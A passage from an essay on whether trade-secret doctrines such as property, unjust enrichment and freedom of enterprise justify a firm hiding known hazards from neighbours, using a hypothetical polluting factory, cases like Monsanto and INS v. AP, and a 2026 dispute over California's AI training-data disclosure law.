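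This is true, but the owners who discovered a fact about the air downwind had also changed that air by releasing vapour into it. The residents are worse off than they would be without the factory, and they have lost clean air, which they had in common with everyone else. Locke wrote that nobody could think himself injured by another man's drinking from a river, even a good long draught, if he had the whole river left, but his example does not cover a man who also pollutes the river.

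So Locke's condition forbids fouling the air, even if the owners disclose it, but does not directly forbid the secret. The secrecy matters because it stops the residents from finding out that the owners have broken the condition. Residents who believe the air is clean cannot ask for it to be restored or for compensation.

Suppose instead that the factory's chemists, drilling for water, discover that the rock under the town gives off radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The factory has nothing to do with the radon. Here the comparison with Nozick's researcher is exact, because the residents are no worse off than if the chemists had never drilled. Many people would still think it monstrous to say nothing, and Locke might have agreed with them. In the *First Treatise* he held that charity entitles a person in extreme need to some of another's surplus if he has no other means to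 live, and the factory would give up less by warning the residents than by giving them a loaf of bread. But that duty to help people in need applies whether or not the helper has done anything to them.

Locke's rule against waste is also a problem for the owners. He objected to a man gathering more fruit than he can eat and letting it rot, because others could have eaten it. The owners use their process notes every day, but they don't use the file on the vapour to make anything. The residents could use that file without taking away any use the owners have for it. The file doesn't rot like fruit, but its warning becomes less useful over time. It could greatly help a family deciding this year whether to move, but would be almost no help to the same family after twenty years of breathing the vapour.

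### Ownership and the pigsty

Even if all these objections fail and the owners' title to the test file is as good as any, they would not be entitled to do whatever they like with it, because ownership has never given anyone that right.

In *Aldred's Case* (1610), an Englishman named Aldred sued a neighbour who had built a pigsty beside his house. The neighbour's side argued that nobody should have so delicate a nose that he cannot bear the smell of hogs. The court found for Aldred, and lawyers still cite the case for the maxim that a man should use his own property so as not to injure another's. Nobody doubted that the neighbour owned his land and his pigs, but his title did not include a right to fill Aldred's house with the stench. The modern law of nuisance gives occupiers a claim against anyone who substantially and unreasonably interferes with their use of their land, whether with the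 smell of pigs or with factory fumes.

The philosophers agree with the judges here. Locke's law of nature, which applies before any property exists, is that "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". He could hardly reject this rule, because his case for property starts from each person's ownership of his own body, and a vapour that damages the residents' lungs damages the first thing they own. Nozick, who defended very strong property rights, wrote that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, but not in someone's chest. Hettinger allowed that people may have a natural right to possess and use what they have made, but only where their use does not harm others.

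Risch mentions nuisance in reply to critics who worry that calling trade secrets property will lead courts to protect them too strongly. He answers that even land is subject to nuisance law, zoning, building codes and public easements, and he suggests paying more attention to these limits and working out what they imply for intangible things. This seems right, and it means that if the owners want the test file treated like land, they have to accept the limits on land as well.

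Not every harm violates someone's rights. A baker may ruin a competitor by opening a shop across the street, and neighbours have to put up with some smoke. A toxic vapour clearly violates the neighbours' rights, but the tank beside the river is a harder case because it has not yet hurt anyone. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held him liable although he had not himself been careless. The rule is that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. That rule would make the tank's owners pay after a disaster, as far as they could, but it would not require them to tell the town about the tank beforehand.

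### Is silence a way of doing harm?

The owners can fairly object that the harm comes from the factory's vapour, and that a test report in a drawer, unlike a knife in someone's chest, injures nobody. They can accept that nuisance law requires them to stop the emissions or pay for them, and still insist that the report is theirs. On this view, keeping quiet is at worst a failure to help, like walking past someone who needs directions.

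That description fits the radon but not the vapour. If a man digs a pit across a footpath, leaves it unlit at night and somebody falls in, he cannot say that he merely failed to help a passer-by. He might have been free to say nothing about a pit that someone else had dug, but because he dug this one, he had to fence it, fill it in or warn people about it. The factory's owners are in his position. The same amount of vapour does more damage when people leave their windows open, so the owners' silence is part of how their factory harms the residents.

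The residents also own things, including their bodies, their houses and gardens, and a legal right to sue anyone who damages them. If the secret's owners wanted to run a drain across a resident's garden, they would have to ask her and probably pay her. But she can't refuse permission for a vapour she has never heard of, or set a price for it. Secrecy lets the owners take for nothing what they would otherwise have to buy, so a person who cares about property has at least as much reason to side with the residents as with the owners.

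A warning may not be enough either. Owners who tell the residents about the vapour but keep releasing it are still poisoning them, just as the neighbour could not have defended the pigsty by putting up a sign. If they instead fit a filter that stops the vapour completely, they are no longer doing any harm, and the limit on ownership gives them no reason to publish how their process used to produce it, although people who breathed it for years still need to know. A firm that contains its hazards has a much better claim to keep its secrets, as long as somebody can check that the filter works.

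The difference between harming and not helping matters less when the owners do more than stay silent. Suppose the technician is about to tell the town about the radon, and the owners ask a court to stop her. They did not cause the radon, but they are now trying to stop someone else from giving a warning, and most people think it is worse to stop a rescue than to fail to attempt one. The owners can reply that the technician would be using their property for the rescue, as if she had grabbed their lifebelt to throw to a drowning man. But very few people would side with an owner who took the lifebelt back, even though he would lose it by letting it go. The survey's owners have a weaker objection, because they would still have the survey after the technician warned the town.

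### What the Supreme Court decided about Monsanto's data

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the constitutional version of the property argument most fully in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Companies must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit tests of its safety before selling it in the United States. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6m on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978 Congress authorised the agency to publish such data even if they contained trade secrets, although it generally excluded manufacturing processes. Congress also let the agency use one company's data to assess another's application, usually after a period of exclusive use or in return for an offer of payment.

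Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property. The trial judge agreed and barred the agency from applying the provisions. He thought the label and the agency's registration of the product could give the public all the reassurance it needed.

The Supreme Court accepted that Monsanto's data could be property. Missouri law treated trade secrets as property, and Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, cited Locke and pointed out that an owner can sell a secret or put it in a trust, and that it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. But whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, so the answer varied with the submission date.

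| Date of submission | Rule on disclosure at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None in the pesticide statute | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose trade secrets | Possibly |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted its newest data, and it did so because it wanted to sell pesticides. Nobody had promised confidentiality for the oldest data, and the industry had worried the public for so long that there was always a good chance the government would decide to disclose. Congress had given an explicit guarantee of confidentiality only in the middle period. A company that had relied on that guarantee and marked its data as trade secrets could have a claim if the agency now broke it.

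That claim was for money. The Court held that a company with a valid claim could sue the government for compensation, so the trial judge had been wrong to stop the agency from acting. The Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the provisions Monsanto had challenged, although commentators sometimes describe the decision as striking down the disclosure provision. It added in a footnote that nothing in its opinion prohibited the agency from disclosing the company's data. So even an owner with a guarantee of secrecy was entitled at most to compensation, and had no right to keep the information from the public.

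Another footnote limits the compensation, and it is probably the most important passage in the opinion for anyone worried about hidden hazards. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the value of a trade secret is the advantage it gives over competitors. If disclosure reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company's profits fall because the product is worth less to customers, and that loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret".

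Suppose that publishing the factory's test file would cost its owners $2m because rivals could infer something about the process, and $8m because the residents would sue. On the Court's reasoning, the owners could claim compensation for the $2m at most. The footnote mentions only lost sales, but it would be strange if a firm could not claim public compensation for lost customers but could claim it for lost lawsuits. The footnote's distinction in constitutional law is much the same as the one between avoided liability and competitive advantage.

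Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. Before 1972, a criminal statute already forbade officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and she saw no reason why Monsanto, "well served by lawyers who undoubtedly do read the Code", could not have relied on it. Her criticism is hard to answer, and it exposes a problem with the whole approach. If an owner may expect only what the law already promises, a legislature can abolish that expectation by announcing in advance that it will disclose the information, so the owner's right is not a natural right as Locke understood it.

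The Court did set limits. The government may not turn private property into public property merely by saying so, and the conditions it attaches to registration must be rationally related to a legitimate interest. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited the Monsanto decision to defend a scheme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and lost. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He read the earlier case as one about selling hazardous substances on condition that the seller discloses their hazards. If that reading is right, the danger was a large part of the reason Monsanto had to accept the condition.

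### Buyers and neighbours

A syrup manufacturer had made a similar argument in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), 65 years before Monsanto. Kansas required the label of a blended table syrup to state the proportions of its ingredients, and the manufacturer objected that this would reveal its formula. The Supreme Court sided with Kansas, holding that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds and processes secret was subject to the state's power to require that "the nature of the product be fairly set forth".

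Kapczynski puts great weight on such cases. Judges of that period regularly struck down labour laws in the name of property and contract, yet she finds that they gave the public "categorical priority" when a trade secret conflicted with its right to know. She thinks lawyers have largely forgotten this. In her view, a legislature may make disclosure a condition of selling something whenever the information helps to show what the product or service is. She argues that companies now use the threat of takings claims to discourage disclosure laws, and says that by 2022 they had blocked or weakened every such state law on drug prices.

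"Forgotten" may be too strong, since the Court quoted *Corn Products* with approval in the Monsanto case. But the best evidence for her complaint is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court held that the requirement would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation, so the state could not enforce it. The judges in the majority gave different reasons. The lead opinion distinguished Monsanto's case on the ground that pesticide companies had received something valuable in return for their data, whereas the tobacco companies would get only permission to go on selling a lawful product.

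That distinction is not very convincing, because Monsanto also got permission to sell its product. The companies had a better argument that they were being made to reveal too much. A complete list of each brand's ingredients includes harmless flavourings and gives rivals a good part of the recipe. Smokers mostly want to know what is in the smoke and what it will do to them. A law requiring disclosure only of ingredients known to be dangerous would have given smokers most of the information they needed while taking much less from the companies.

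xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now pressing a takings claim against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company calls the required disclosures "per se takings", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, because they would reveal the sources, sizes and purposes of its datasets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found xAI "not likely to succeed" on the takings claim as it had pleaded it, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

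xAI's most promising argument may be about timing. The law covers systems released since January 2022, before California enacted it, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* suggests that their developers could not have taken the duty into account when they invested. But nobody had promised them secrecy, as Congress had promised Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, and California says that xAI has not identified a single specific secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label. This puts the case in the line of the syrup and the cigarettes, since it is mainly about what users may learn about a product. Other AI laws ask more directly about dangers to people who never use it.

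Most of these disputes are about buyers. The Kansas judges could appeal to fair dealing because a seller of syrup ought to let his customers know how much of it is corn. Kapczynski's principle has the same limit, since it covers only information that shows what a product or service is. The vapour is not part of the weatherproof coating, so a customer in another state can know everything about the tin he is buying without learning what the factory released into the air while making it. The residents downwind may never buy a tin.

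In the Monsanto case, the Court thought publishing the safety data would help people judge the risks of using a pesticide, and would also let the public check the agency's decisions. Someone who lives beside a sprayed field has as much interest in those decisions as the farmer who buys the spray, and the disclosure provision did not make her prove she was a customer. She cannot complain of unfair dealing, because she has dealt with nobody, so she has to rely on the rule Aldred relied on, that nobody's property includes a right to injure the neighbors.

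## Can unjust enrichment justify secrecy towards people who are not competitors?

A firm can give up the claim that it owns its test file and still object to others profiting from the work that went into it. Lawyers call such a profit unjust enrichment. A claim has three elements: the defendant has gained something, the gain came at the claimant's expense, and the defendant has no just ground for keeping it. The remedy, restitution, requires the defendant to return the gain or pay for it. If a customer pays the same bill twice by mistake, the shop has to return the second payment even though it has done nothing wrong.

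### Reaping without sowing

The rival who bribes the technician for the factory's process notes seems to fit this description. He gains by saving the $20m that the owners spent on research. He gains at their expense because he can undersell them, and the bribe doesn't justify keeping that advantage. The complaint doesn't depend on whether anyone will do less research in future. If a market is supposed to reward effort, it is unfair for a firm to let a competitor pay for research and then use the results to undercut that competitor.

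The best-known use of this reasoning is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The Associated Press (AP), an association of newspapers, gathered news at great expense and telegraphed it to its members. Its rival, the International News Service (INS), copied the news from bulletin boards and early editions in eastern cities and wired it west. Because of the time difference, INS's customers could print the stories as early as AP's members, and occasionally earlier. The news was already public and nobody held copyright in it, but the Court upheld an order against INS, saying that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown".

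The Court called the news "quasi property" only between the two competitors. It assumed that AP had no property rights in the news against the public once a member had published it. Anyone who bought a newspaper could share its contents for free, as long as this did not unreasonably interfere with AP's business.

Three justices in *INS v. AP* thought even this went too far, and two of them wrote opinions. Holmes (1918) wrote that property "does not arise from value", and that people may deliberately destroy many valuable things without paying compensation. Brandeis (1918) stressed that INS had learned the news lawfully, by reading public bulletins and newspapers it had bought. If they were right, profiting from somebody else's work is not wrong in itself, and AP needed to show something more.

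### Free rides that nobody minds

Gordon (1992), in *On Owning Information*, points out that a general ban on reaping without sowing would make culture impossible, because everyone's education is a free ride on earlier people's efforts. Free rides are also common in markets. She quotes a judge as saying that makers of seat covers profit from the popularity of General Motors' cars, and bakers of hot dog rolls from the popularity of hot dogs. The ordinary rule is that people don't have to pay for benefits they did not agree to buy.

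Trade secret law permits very large free rides. Suppose a second rival buys a tin of the factory's coating and works out the recipe for $1m. He has saved $19m, and he may take as many sales from the owners as the briber does, but the law lets him keep his profits. The two rivals have gained almost the same amount at the owners' expense, so the bribe, rather than the size of the gain, explains why only one of them has done wrong.

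Claeys (2011) argues in *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy* that unjust enrichment is a corrective field of law, meaning it remedies violations of norms that come from elsewhere. If a customer pays a shop twice, the shop has to return the second payment because the money belonged to her and she did not owe it. Similarly, a court cannot tell whether a rival's gain is unjust until it knows what the owner of the secret was entitled to, and unjust enrichment does not define that entitlement.

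This objection seems right. Making the briber hand over what he saved is still a sensible remedy if the bribery was wrong on other grounds. But an owner who wants to justify secrecy has to base the right itself on property, confidence or some other source. Claeys prefers a usufruct, a property right to use something. *Intellectual Usufructs* compares trade secrets to a landowner's right to use the river that flows past his land. But like the drinker in Locke's example, the landowner has no right to pollute the river.

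Gordon tries to find out how much of the complaint about free riding survives these difficulties. She proposes several conditions that a claimant should have to meet:

- The defendant knowingly copied the work and could have bargained for permission, while its creator had no practical way to make him pay.
- The copying takes sales from a market that the creator serves or is about to enter.
- The use is not of a kind that creators commonly make of one another's work and that evens out over time.
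- The creator produced the work deliberately, expected to sell or control it, did more than the law already required, and marked the work as owned.

She thinks that meeting all of these conditions gives a creator only one reason in their favour, which free speech or another public interest may outweigh. She designed the conditions for disputes about copying, but they are a good test of whether a resident who learns about the vapour is free-riding.

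### What does the resident gain?

Suppose the technician gives the test file to a woman who lives downwind, and she shuts her windows and telephones a lawyer. She isn't going to sell coatings, and she hasn't saved any development costs. At most, the owners can say she has saved the cost of testing the air herself, perhaps $5,000. But she would have had no reason to test the air if the factory had not put a toxic vapour into it, so she does not owe the owners for the warning.

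The owners may well lose money because the resident has read the file, and they may lose millions if she sues. But Gordon takes "at the plaintiff's expense" to mean that the defendant is competing for the plaintiff's customers, and the resident is not. Any damages she wins would compensate her for what the vapour did to her. They would not unjustly enrich her, just as a creditor is not unjustly enriched when he finds out where his debtor lives and collects the debt.

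The resident also has an excellent ground for keeping what she has learned, because it concerns her own lungs. The condition about legal duties counts against the owners too if a regulator ordered the test, since they only did what the law required. If they ran it voluntarily, they presumably wanted to know about their own emissions and did not expect to sell the results to the neighbours.

Gordon mentions a misanthropic scientist who prefers not to share her cure for AIDS. If unjust enrichment requires competition, she would have no claim against anyone who used the cure, because she has no sales for them to take. The factory's owners have a weaker claim than she does because, unlike her, they created the risk to others.

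The owners' best case is the radon that their chemists found by chance, because a resident who hears about it is better off than if the owners had never drilled. But the resident takes no customers from the factory, and Gordon would not usually reward people for information they come across by chance. If the chemists had been looking for radon and a court relaxed the requirement of competition, the owners could ask the residents to pay a share of the survey's cost. Even then, unjust enrichment would not justify keeping the survey secret and leaving residents at risk of lung cancer, because the remedy for an unpaid-for benefit is payment.

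### Competitors can read warnings too

The owners might concede all this and reply that they cannot warn only the residents. A rival's chemist could also read a notice on the factory gate, and the chemical's name may reveal the recipe. Warning the residents, who would not be free-riding, could therefore let a competitor free-ride on the owners' work.

This is a serious problem, because publishing a trade secret normally destroys it. AP had the same problem, since its news was on public bulletin boards, where INS's staff read it along with everybody else. The Court restricted what the competitor could do with the news rather than letting AP keep it from the public. On that model, a rival's chemist who lives downwind could read the factory's notice, shut her windows and tell the whole street, but she could not use the notice at work to make a competing coating.

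A legislature could limit such a rule to a few years. The order against INS likewise only postponed its use of AP's news. Or the legislature could let competitors use the information if they paid, as in the scheme for published toxicity studies. According to Gordon, Brandeis thought that a legislature dealing with news might prefer fixed damages to an injunction. The payment could depend on what the owner lost or what the rival gained. *Lost Profits and Unjust-Enrichment Damages for the Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* compares these two measures for stolen secrets. It finds that owners do better if they recover their lost profits, but that rivals have less incentive to misappropriate if they must give up their gains.

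None of these remedies would work perfectly. News goes stale within hours, whereas a recipe may stay valuable for decades. AP could detect copying by reading INS's newspapers, but a rival who had inferred a catalyst from a warning could claim to have found it independently, and a factory abroad might ignore the rule. Forbidding competitors to use published facts can also do harm, since the person best placed to invent a safer coating may well work for one of them.

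The owners may also be exaggerating how much a warning reveals. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished copying a rival's news story from using it as a "tip" to investigate with one's own reporters. AP admitted using rivals' stories as tips, and the Court was inclined to accept the distinction. A warning that names a toxic solvent is usually closer to a tip than to a recipe. If a rival reads it and spends another $10m working out how to make the coating, he has done a fair amount of the work himself.

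So the owners would probably lose something to competitors even with the best available rules. This is a reason to word the warning carefully and to weigh the lost research against the harm a warning would prevent, but not to conclude that the residents have treated the owners unfairly.

### Are the owners unjustly enriched?

The residents can use the same argument against the owners. Suppose a filter costing $3m a year would stop the vapour. The owners don't install it, so they save $3m a year while the residents breathe the vapour. No resident agreed to this or was paid for it. The three elements of unjust enrichment seem to fit the owners much better than they fit the woman with the test file.

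Courts sometimes take away a gain even when the claimant has lost nothing. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), one of the cases Gordon cites, a Kentucky man ran tours through a cave that extended under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no entrance to the cave, so he could not have run tours himself, but the court awarded him a share of the profits. The residents could say that the owners are using their air in much the same way.

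Claeys's objection applies to this argument as well. The neighbour won because he already had a right to the ground beneath his land, so the residents also need a right that the owners have violated. They have one in the case of the vapour, which enters their houses and damages their bodies. Such a right is harder to identify in the case of the tank beside the river. Suppose the tank stands there for ten years without failing, and the owners save $8m by not fitting a safer valve. The town has been in danger the whole time, but nothing has entered anyone's property or body.

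The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar difficulty in *Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babstock* (2020). The claimants said that a lottery corporation's video gambling machines were deceptive and that it should have provided safe games. They asked only for its profits, which they put at $60m to $90m a year, according to MLT Aikins' *A Long Waive Goodbye*. Their arguments included unjust enrichment, and the majority held that none of these arguments had a chance of success, according to the Court's *Case in Brief*. On negligence, in a passage that the law firm Lenczner Slaght quotes, the majority wrote that there is "no right to be free from the prospect of damage", which means that carelessness wrongs somebody only when it harms her.

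The decision does not entirely rule out a claim by the residents. The gamblers had a contract with the corporation, whereas the factory's owners cannot point to any bargain with the town. Davies' *Gambling on a Novel Cause of Action* notes that courts can still strip profits from trespassers and people who breach a confidence, even if the claimant proves no loss, and that it remains undecided whether they can do so for negligence that has caused a loss. That might help people whom the vapour has made ill, but not people who live near a tank that has not failed.

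Secretly exposing the residents to a risk may be morally wrong even before it causes the harm that the law requires. A trustee who bets his client's savings at a casino and wins has still wronged her, and the law makes him give up the winnings. But he had promised to look after her money, whereas the factory's owners have promised the town nothing. The residents would need a more general right not to have serious risks imposed on them without their knowledge. If they have that right, the owners' enrichment makes the violation look worse, but the owners would wrong the residents even if they made no money.

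Even with such a right, it would be hard to decide how much the owners should pay, and to whom. Weinrib argues in *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* that a court should award a claimant the defendant's gain only if that gain corresponds to part of the injustice done to her. If 10,000 people live near the tank, it isn't obvious that each of them is entitled to $800 of the money saved on the valve. Nearly everybody also imposes some risk on other people, and we don't think drivers owe pedestrians a fee for each safe journey. Gordon's condition about uses that even out may partly explain why, since most drivers also face danger from other drivers. The residents, however, don't expose the owners to a similar risk in return.

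The argument is also mainly about payment. In principle the owners could put $3m a year into a fund for the residents without mentioning the vapour. But the residents could not tell whether this was enough, or choose to have clean air instead, so the payment would not make up for their lack of consent. After a disaster, the owners' gain would be much too small a measure of what they owed, because they would have saved $8m on the valve while the town suffered $10bn of damage.

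The reversed argument is probably more useful to the residents as a defence. INS argued that AP had copied its stories too and so came to court with "unclean hands", a traditional objection to people who ask a court for fairness after behaving unfairly in the same matter. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the charge because the evidence did not show that AP had copied wholesale. The factory's owners would find the objection harder to answer if they sued the woman with the test file for taking something from them without paying. She could reply that they had been doing the same to her for years, without having to work out how much they had saved.

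## Does freedom of enterprise include a freedom to stay silent about risk?

The factory's owners could drop every argument about money and reply that they don't have to tell people what they know. People usually have no such duty. Cooks may keep their recipes secret, and novelists their plots, without having to show that their silence encourages innovation or that they own what they are hiding. The owners would say that running a business is one of the things free people do, and that they didn't give up the freedom to stay silent when they opened a factory.

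The argument from liberty supports the owners' silence more directly than the earlier arguments do. It starts with the freedom to stay silent, which the owners rely on when they say nothing to the residents. The earlier arguments, from rewards for research, property and unjust enrichment, are mainly reasons to stop other people from taking or using a secret.

### Control over one's own ideas

The philosopher Lynn Sharp Paine made the argument in *Trade Secrets and the Justification of Intellectual Property* (1991), a reply to Hettinger. Hettinger had looked for a single justification for patents, copyright and trade secrets, settled on incentives, and suggested that the law might do without most trade secrets. Paine compared this to deciding that the essential purpose of cutlery is to cut and then redesigning spoons to fit that purpose.

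In her view, people have a right to decide whether, when and to whom they first disclose their ideas. Our thoughts are closely tied to our sense of who we are, and how others see us depends partly on what we choose to express. A law that made people reveal their thoughts would take away this control. It would probably also change what they think, just as people may write differently in a diary if they know their parents read it.

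Paine then argues that a person doesn't lose this right by writing an idea down or telling a friend in confidence. If she did, people would have to choose between telling nobody and telling everybody, and they would leave a great deal unsaid. Friendship, medical care and business partnerships all require telling some people and not others. She also keeps the right when somebody tricks her into talking, so the law should give her a remedy against people who get her ideas by deceit, theft or bribery.

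Paine's theory explains some features of trade secret law that incentives do not. The law protects customer lists, although every business would keep one anyway. It also permits reverse engineering, which a law designed mainly to reward inventors would presumably forbid. A chemist who analyses a tin of paint from a shop has not overridden anybody's decision to keep quiet, because the secret's owners decided to sell the tin. The theory is also close to an older view of trade secret law. According to Kapczynski, the law was once about fair competition and commercial morality, and lawyers only later recast it as intellectual property.

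Others would extend the argument from thought to commerce. The essay *Freedom, Creativity, and Intellectual Property* defends economic freedom as a human right and values creative work as self-expression as well as a source of growth. On that view, a firm's freedom to develop a product in private has moral as well as practical value.

These arguments make an excellent case against the rival who bribed the technician, but they less clearly cover the test file. Paine says it is immaterial whether a person's ideas are opinions, plans or facts, though her reasons apply much better to opinions and plans. A chemist forced to publish her private doubts about her employer loses something personal, but it is hard to see what she loses if the factory publishes an air sampler reading, which would be the same whoever switched the machine on.

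### Who has to justify what?

Paine and Hettinger also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Hettinger's comparison with stolen apples suggests that he puts it on anyone who wants to restrict the use of ideas. C4SIF's *Hettinger v. Paine* (2022) quotes him asking why one person should have an exclusive right to something "which all people could possess and use concurrently".

Paine replies that ideas are not natural resources, lying about like land before anyone fenced it. They come from people, who may or may not want to share them, so the burden falls on whoever demands disclosure. She adds that we talk about obligations to disclose, which suggests that we take silence to be the normal state of affairs. Otherwise we would talk about rights to conceal. (Sometimes we do. American police officers have to tell suspects about one.)

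Paine admits that she can't tell how deep the disagreement goes, because Hettinger does not say how good a reason must be to meet his burden. She expects the two approaches to give different results mainly where neither confidentiality nor openness is critical to "immediate human needs". The coating recipe is such a case. Nobody's life depends on publishing or hiding it, so the starting point may well decide the matter. The vapour is different because, if everyone agrees that it is toxic, the residents can meet Paine's burden by pointing out that they are breathing it.

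The burden of justification matters much more when outsiders don't know whether there is a danger. Suppose a factory's owners have 200 test files, and three of them show that something there is harming people. Residents who had to justify opening a file would fail, because the evidence they need is inside it. The owners have read all 200, so they could at least try to justify keeping each one closed. It seems fairer to put the burden on the side that has the evidence, as courts sometimes do when only one party can know the facts.

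Paine's defenders can reasonably reply that the same reasoning would let the police read 200 private diaries to find three that contain murder plans. Most people would not allow this, even knowing that some murders would go ahead as a result. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether a company's test files are like diaries.

### Whose freedom is it?

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok explained that people need some control over what others know about them to protect four elements of autonomy: identity, plans, action and property. Lee reproduces the passage in *Bok*. For example, a woman may want to decide when to tell people that she is ill, and an employee can't easily look for another job if her boss reads her applications. Bok wrote that human beings "could not remain either sane or free" without any control over secrecy and openness.

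A company can't go mad, and it is doubtful that it has an identity in the relevant sense, but it does make plans and carry them out. A rival who learned when the owners planned to launch the factory's next coating could spoil the launch, so Bok's list gives them a reason to keep the date secret. But nobody could learn the owners' plans from the emissions figures. Bok also claims only that people need *some* control, which they can have without controlling everything.

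The residents have plans too. A couple deciding whether to raise their children in a house downwind can't plan sensibly or act to protect themselves if they have a false belief about the air. Autonomy is therefore at stake on both sides, but only the residents could lose all four of Bok's elements.

Hettinger denied that companies have privacy interests. The obvious reply is that companies consist of people, who do. A liberty argument for trade secrets has to identify people whose freedom the secrets protect, a requirement captured well by the title of Madhavi Sunder's *Trade Secret and Human Freedom* (2013).

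Paine herself asks whether it matters if the secret belongs to a company of two people or of 100,000. She argues that people inside companies benefit when the law protects confidences, without claiming that the larger company has a personality. Without that protection, more employers would hire relatives and friends, as in Sherwood's study, and people without connections would find it harder to get work. Small firms would also suffer, since a venture capitalist who saw their cookie recipe could sell it to a multinational instead of investing. People who work together also form a group partly by knowing things that others don't.

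These are good reasons to protect the process notes, but they don't give anyone at the factory an interest in keeping the residents ignorant. If the file contains staff blood tests, the owners can remove the names, because the residents want to know how many workers fell ill and don't need to know which ones. The technician would probably still feel she belonged if the owners published the air readings, and she may want them published if she lives nearby.

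A company's secrecy can also restrict its employees' freedom. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) argues that confidentiality agreements let large firms cut employees off from their own knowledge indefinitely and without geographic limit. Even if the technician's promise binds her, it would be odd to defend the owners' power to silence her as respect for her freedom of expression.

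### Lamps at Apple

So the company's files don't seem much like diaries, but the owners may not need that comparison to defend secrecy. *None of Your Business Ethics* (Caulfield, 2021) defends a wide moral privilege of corporate secrecy without assuming that companies have any autonomy or privacy.

Caulfield relies on a distinction between a right and a privilege. A right is a claim on other people's conduct. If a woman has a right to keep the colour of her coat secret, her friends must not look in her wardrobe. A privilege is only the absence of other people's claims on one's own conduct. A company might have no right to have others leave its information alone, and still do nothing wrong by declining to hand it over. Caulfield thinks that critics who infer "companies must be transparent" from "companies have no privacy" have missed this possibility. Their conclusion follows only if secrecy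 always needs an excuse.

Caulfield argues that keeping a secret, unlike lying or breaking a promise, is not wrong by default. He imagines a customer who telephones Apple's in-house architect and demands to know how many lamps there are at its headquarters. The architect has the number in front of her and could easily share it. Most people would say that she doesn't need a reason to refuse, though she would need one if she had promised to tell the customer.

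Caulfield doubts that Apple may refuse only because answering takes a moment of her time. She still seems to have no duty to tell the caller the number if she would profit from answering, or if they both had brain implants that could transmit it in a thousandth of a millisecond. He adds that if so small a burden could cancel a duty to answer, she probably never had that duty.

This is convincing about the number of lamps at Apple, because nobody is worse off for not knowing it. Secrecy is not wrong in itself, and it is a mistake to assume that any secretive company is hiding wrongdoing. But Caulfield himself remarks that questions about a company's environmental impact seem much more morally salient. His point about tiny costs also supports a duty to disclose some risks. If a duty that disappears at the slightest cost was never real, a duty that remains despite a cost probably is. Hardly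 anyone would excuse the owners from warning people about the vapour because it would cost $2,000 to print a leaflet and put it through every door.

The privilege has other limits, most of which Caulfield states. He argues that it exists but largely leaves its scope for later, and he sets aside what sellers must tell buyers about their products. He also says that a secret may be permissible even when every available way of keeping it is impermissible. The architect can politely decline to answer. But if a resident asks the factory's manager whether the air is safe and he declines to answer, she will suspect that it isn't. He may be able to keep the secret only by lying, which the privilege doesn't cover.

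Most importantly for the residents, Caulfield treats disclosure as a means to an end. He compares it to a duty of aid, which applies only when information can help someone in a bad situation. A firm that can achieve the required end without disclosing anything may stay silent. This covers owners who install a filter, but not owners who neither stop the vapour nor mention it, because they have a duty not to poison people and have done nothing to fulfil it.

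Caulfield's argument depends heavily on the kind of stakeholder he has in mind, as his answer to a related problem shows. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which people suspect, from deep secrets, which they never imagine. The lowest price a house seller will accept is a shallow secret because the buyer knows there is one, while an online shopper may have no idea that the next customer sees a different price. Caulfield replies that even if deep secrets are unfair in bargaining, a company need only correct the false expectation, which it can do by announcing that it may or may not be charging different people different prices.

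The vapour is a very deep secret. Suppose the owners put up a sign reading "This factory may or may not be releasing toxic vapour." A shopper who reads an equivalent notice about prices can compare them in a minute, but a resident would have to pay for a laboratory test. The resident would also have the same reason to test every other factory in the district, because they would all soon have identical signs.

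A privilege of this kind also does not protect its holder against a law that requires disclosure. In his second essay, Caulfield defends employers who keep salaries secret but takes no position on whether the law should make them publish those salaries. Someone could accept everything he says about secrecy and still vote for a law requiring factories to report their emissions.

### Business freedom and compelled speech

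Owners may invoke constitutional rights against such a law. Article 16 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The EU's Court of Justice has read it as leaving governments a lot of room to regulate business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the law required a broadcaster that had bought exclusive rights to football matches to let competitors show short extracts in news reports, and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. The Court upheld the law because the public's interest in information could outweigh the broadcaster's freedom to set its own price.

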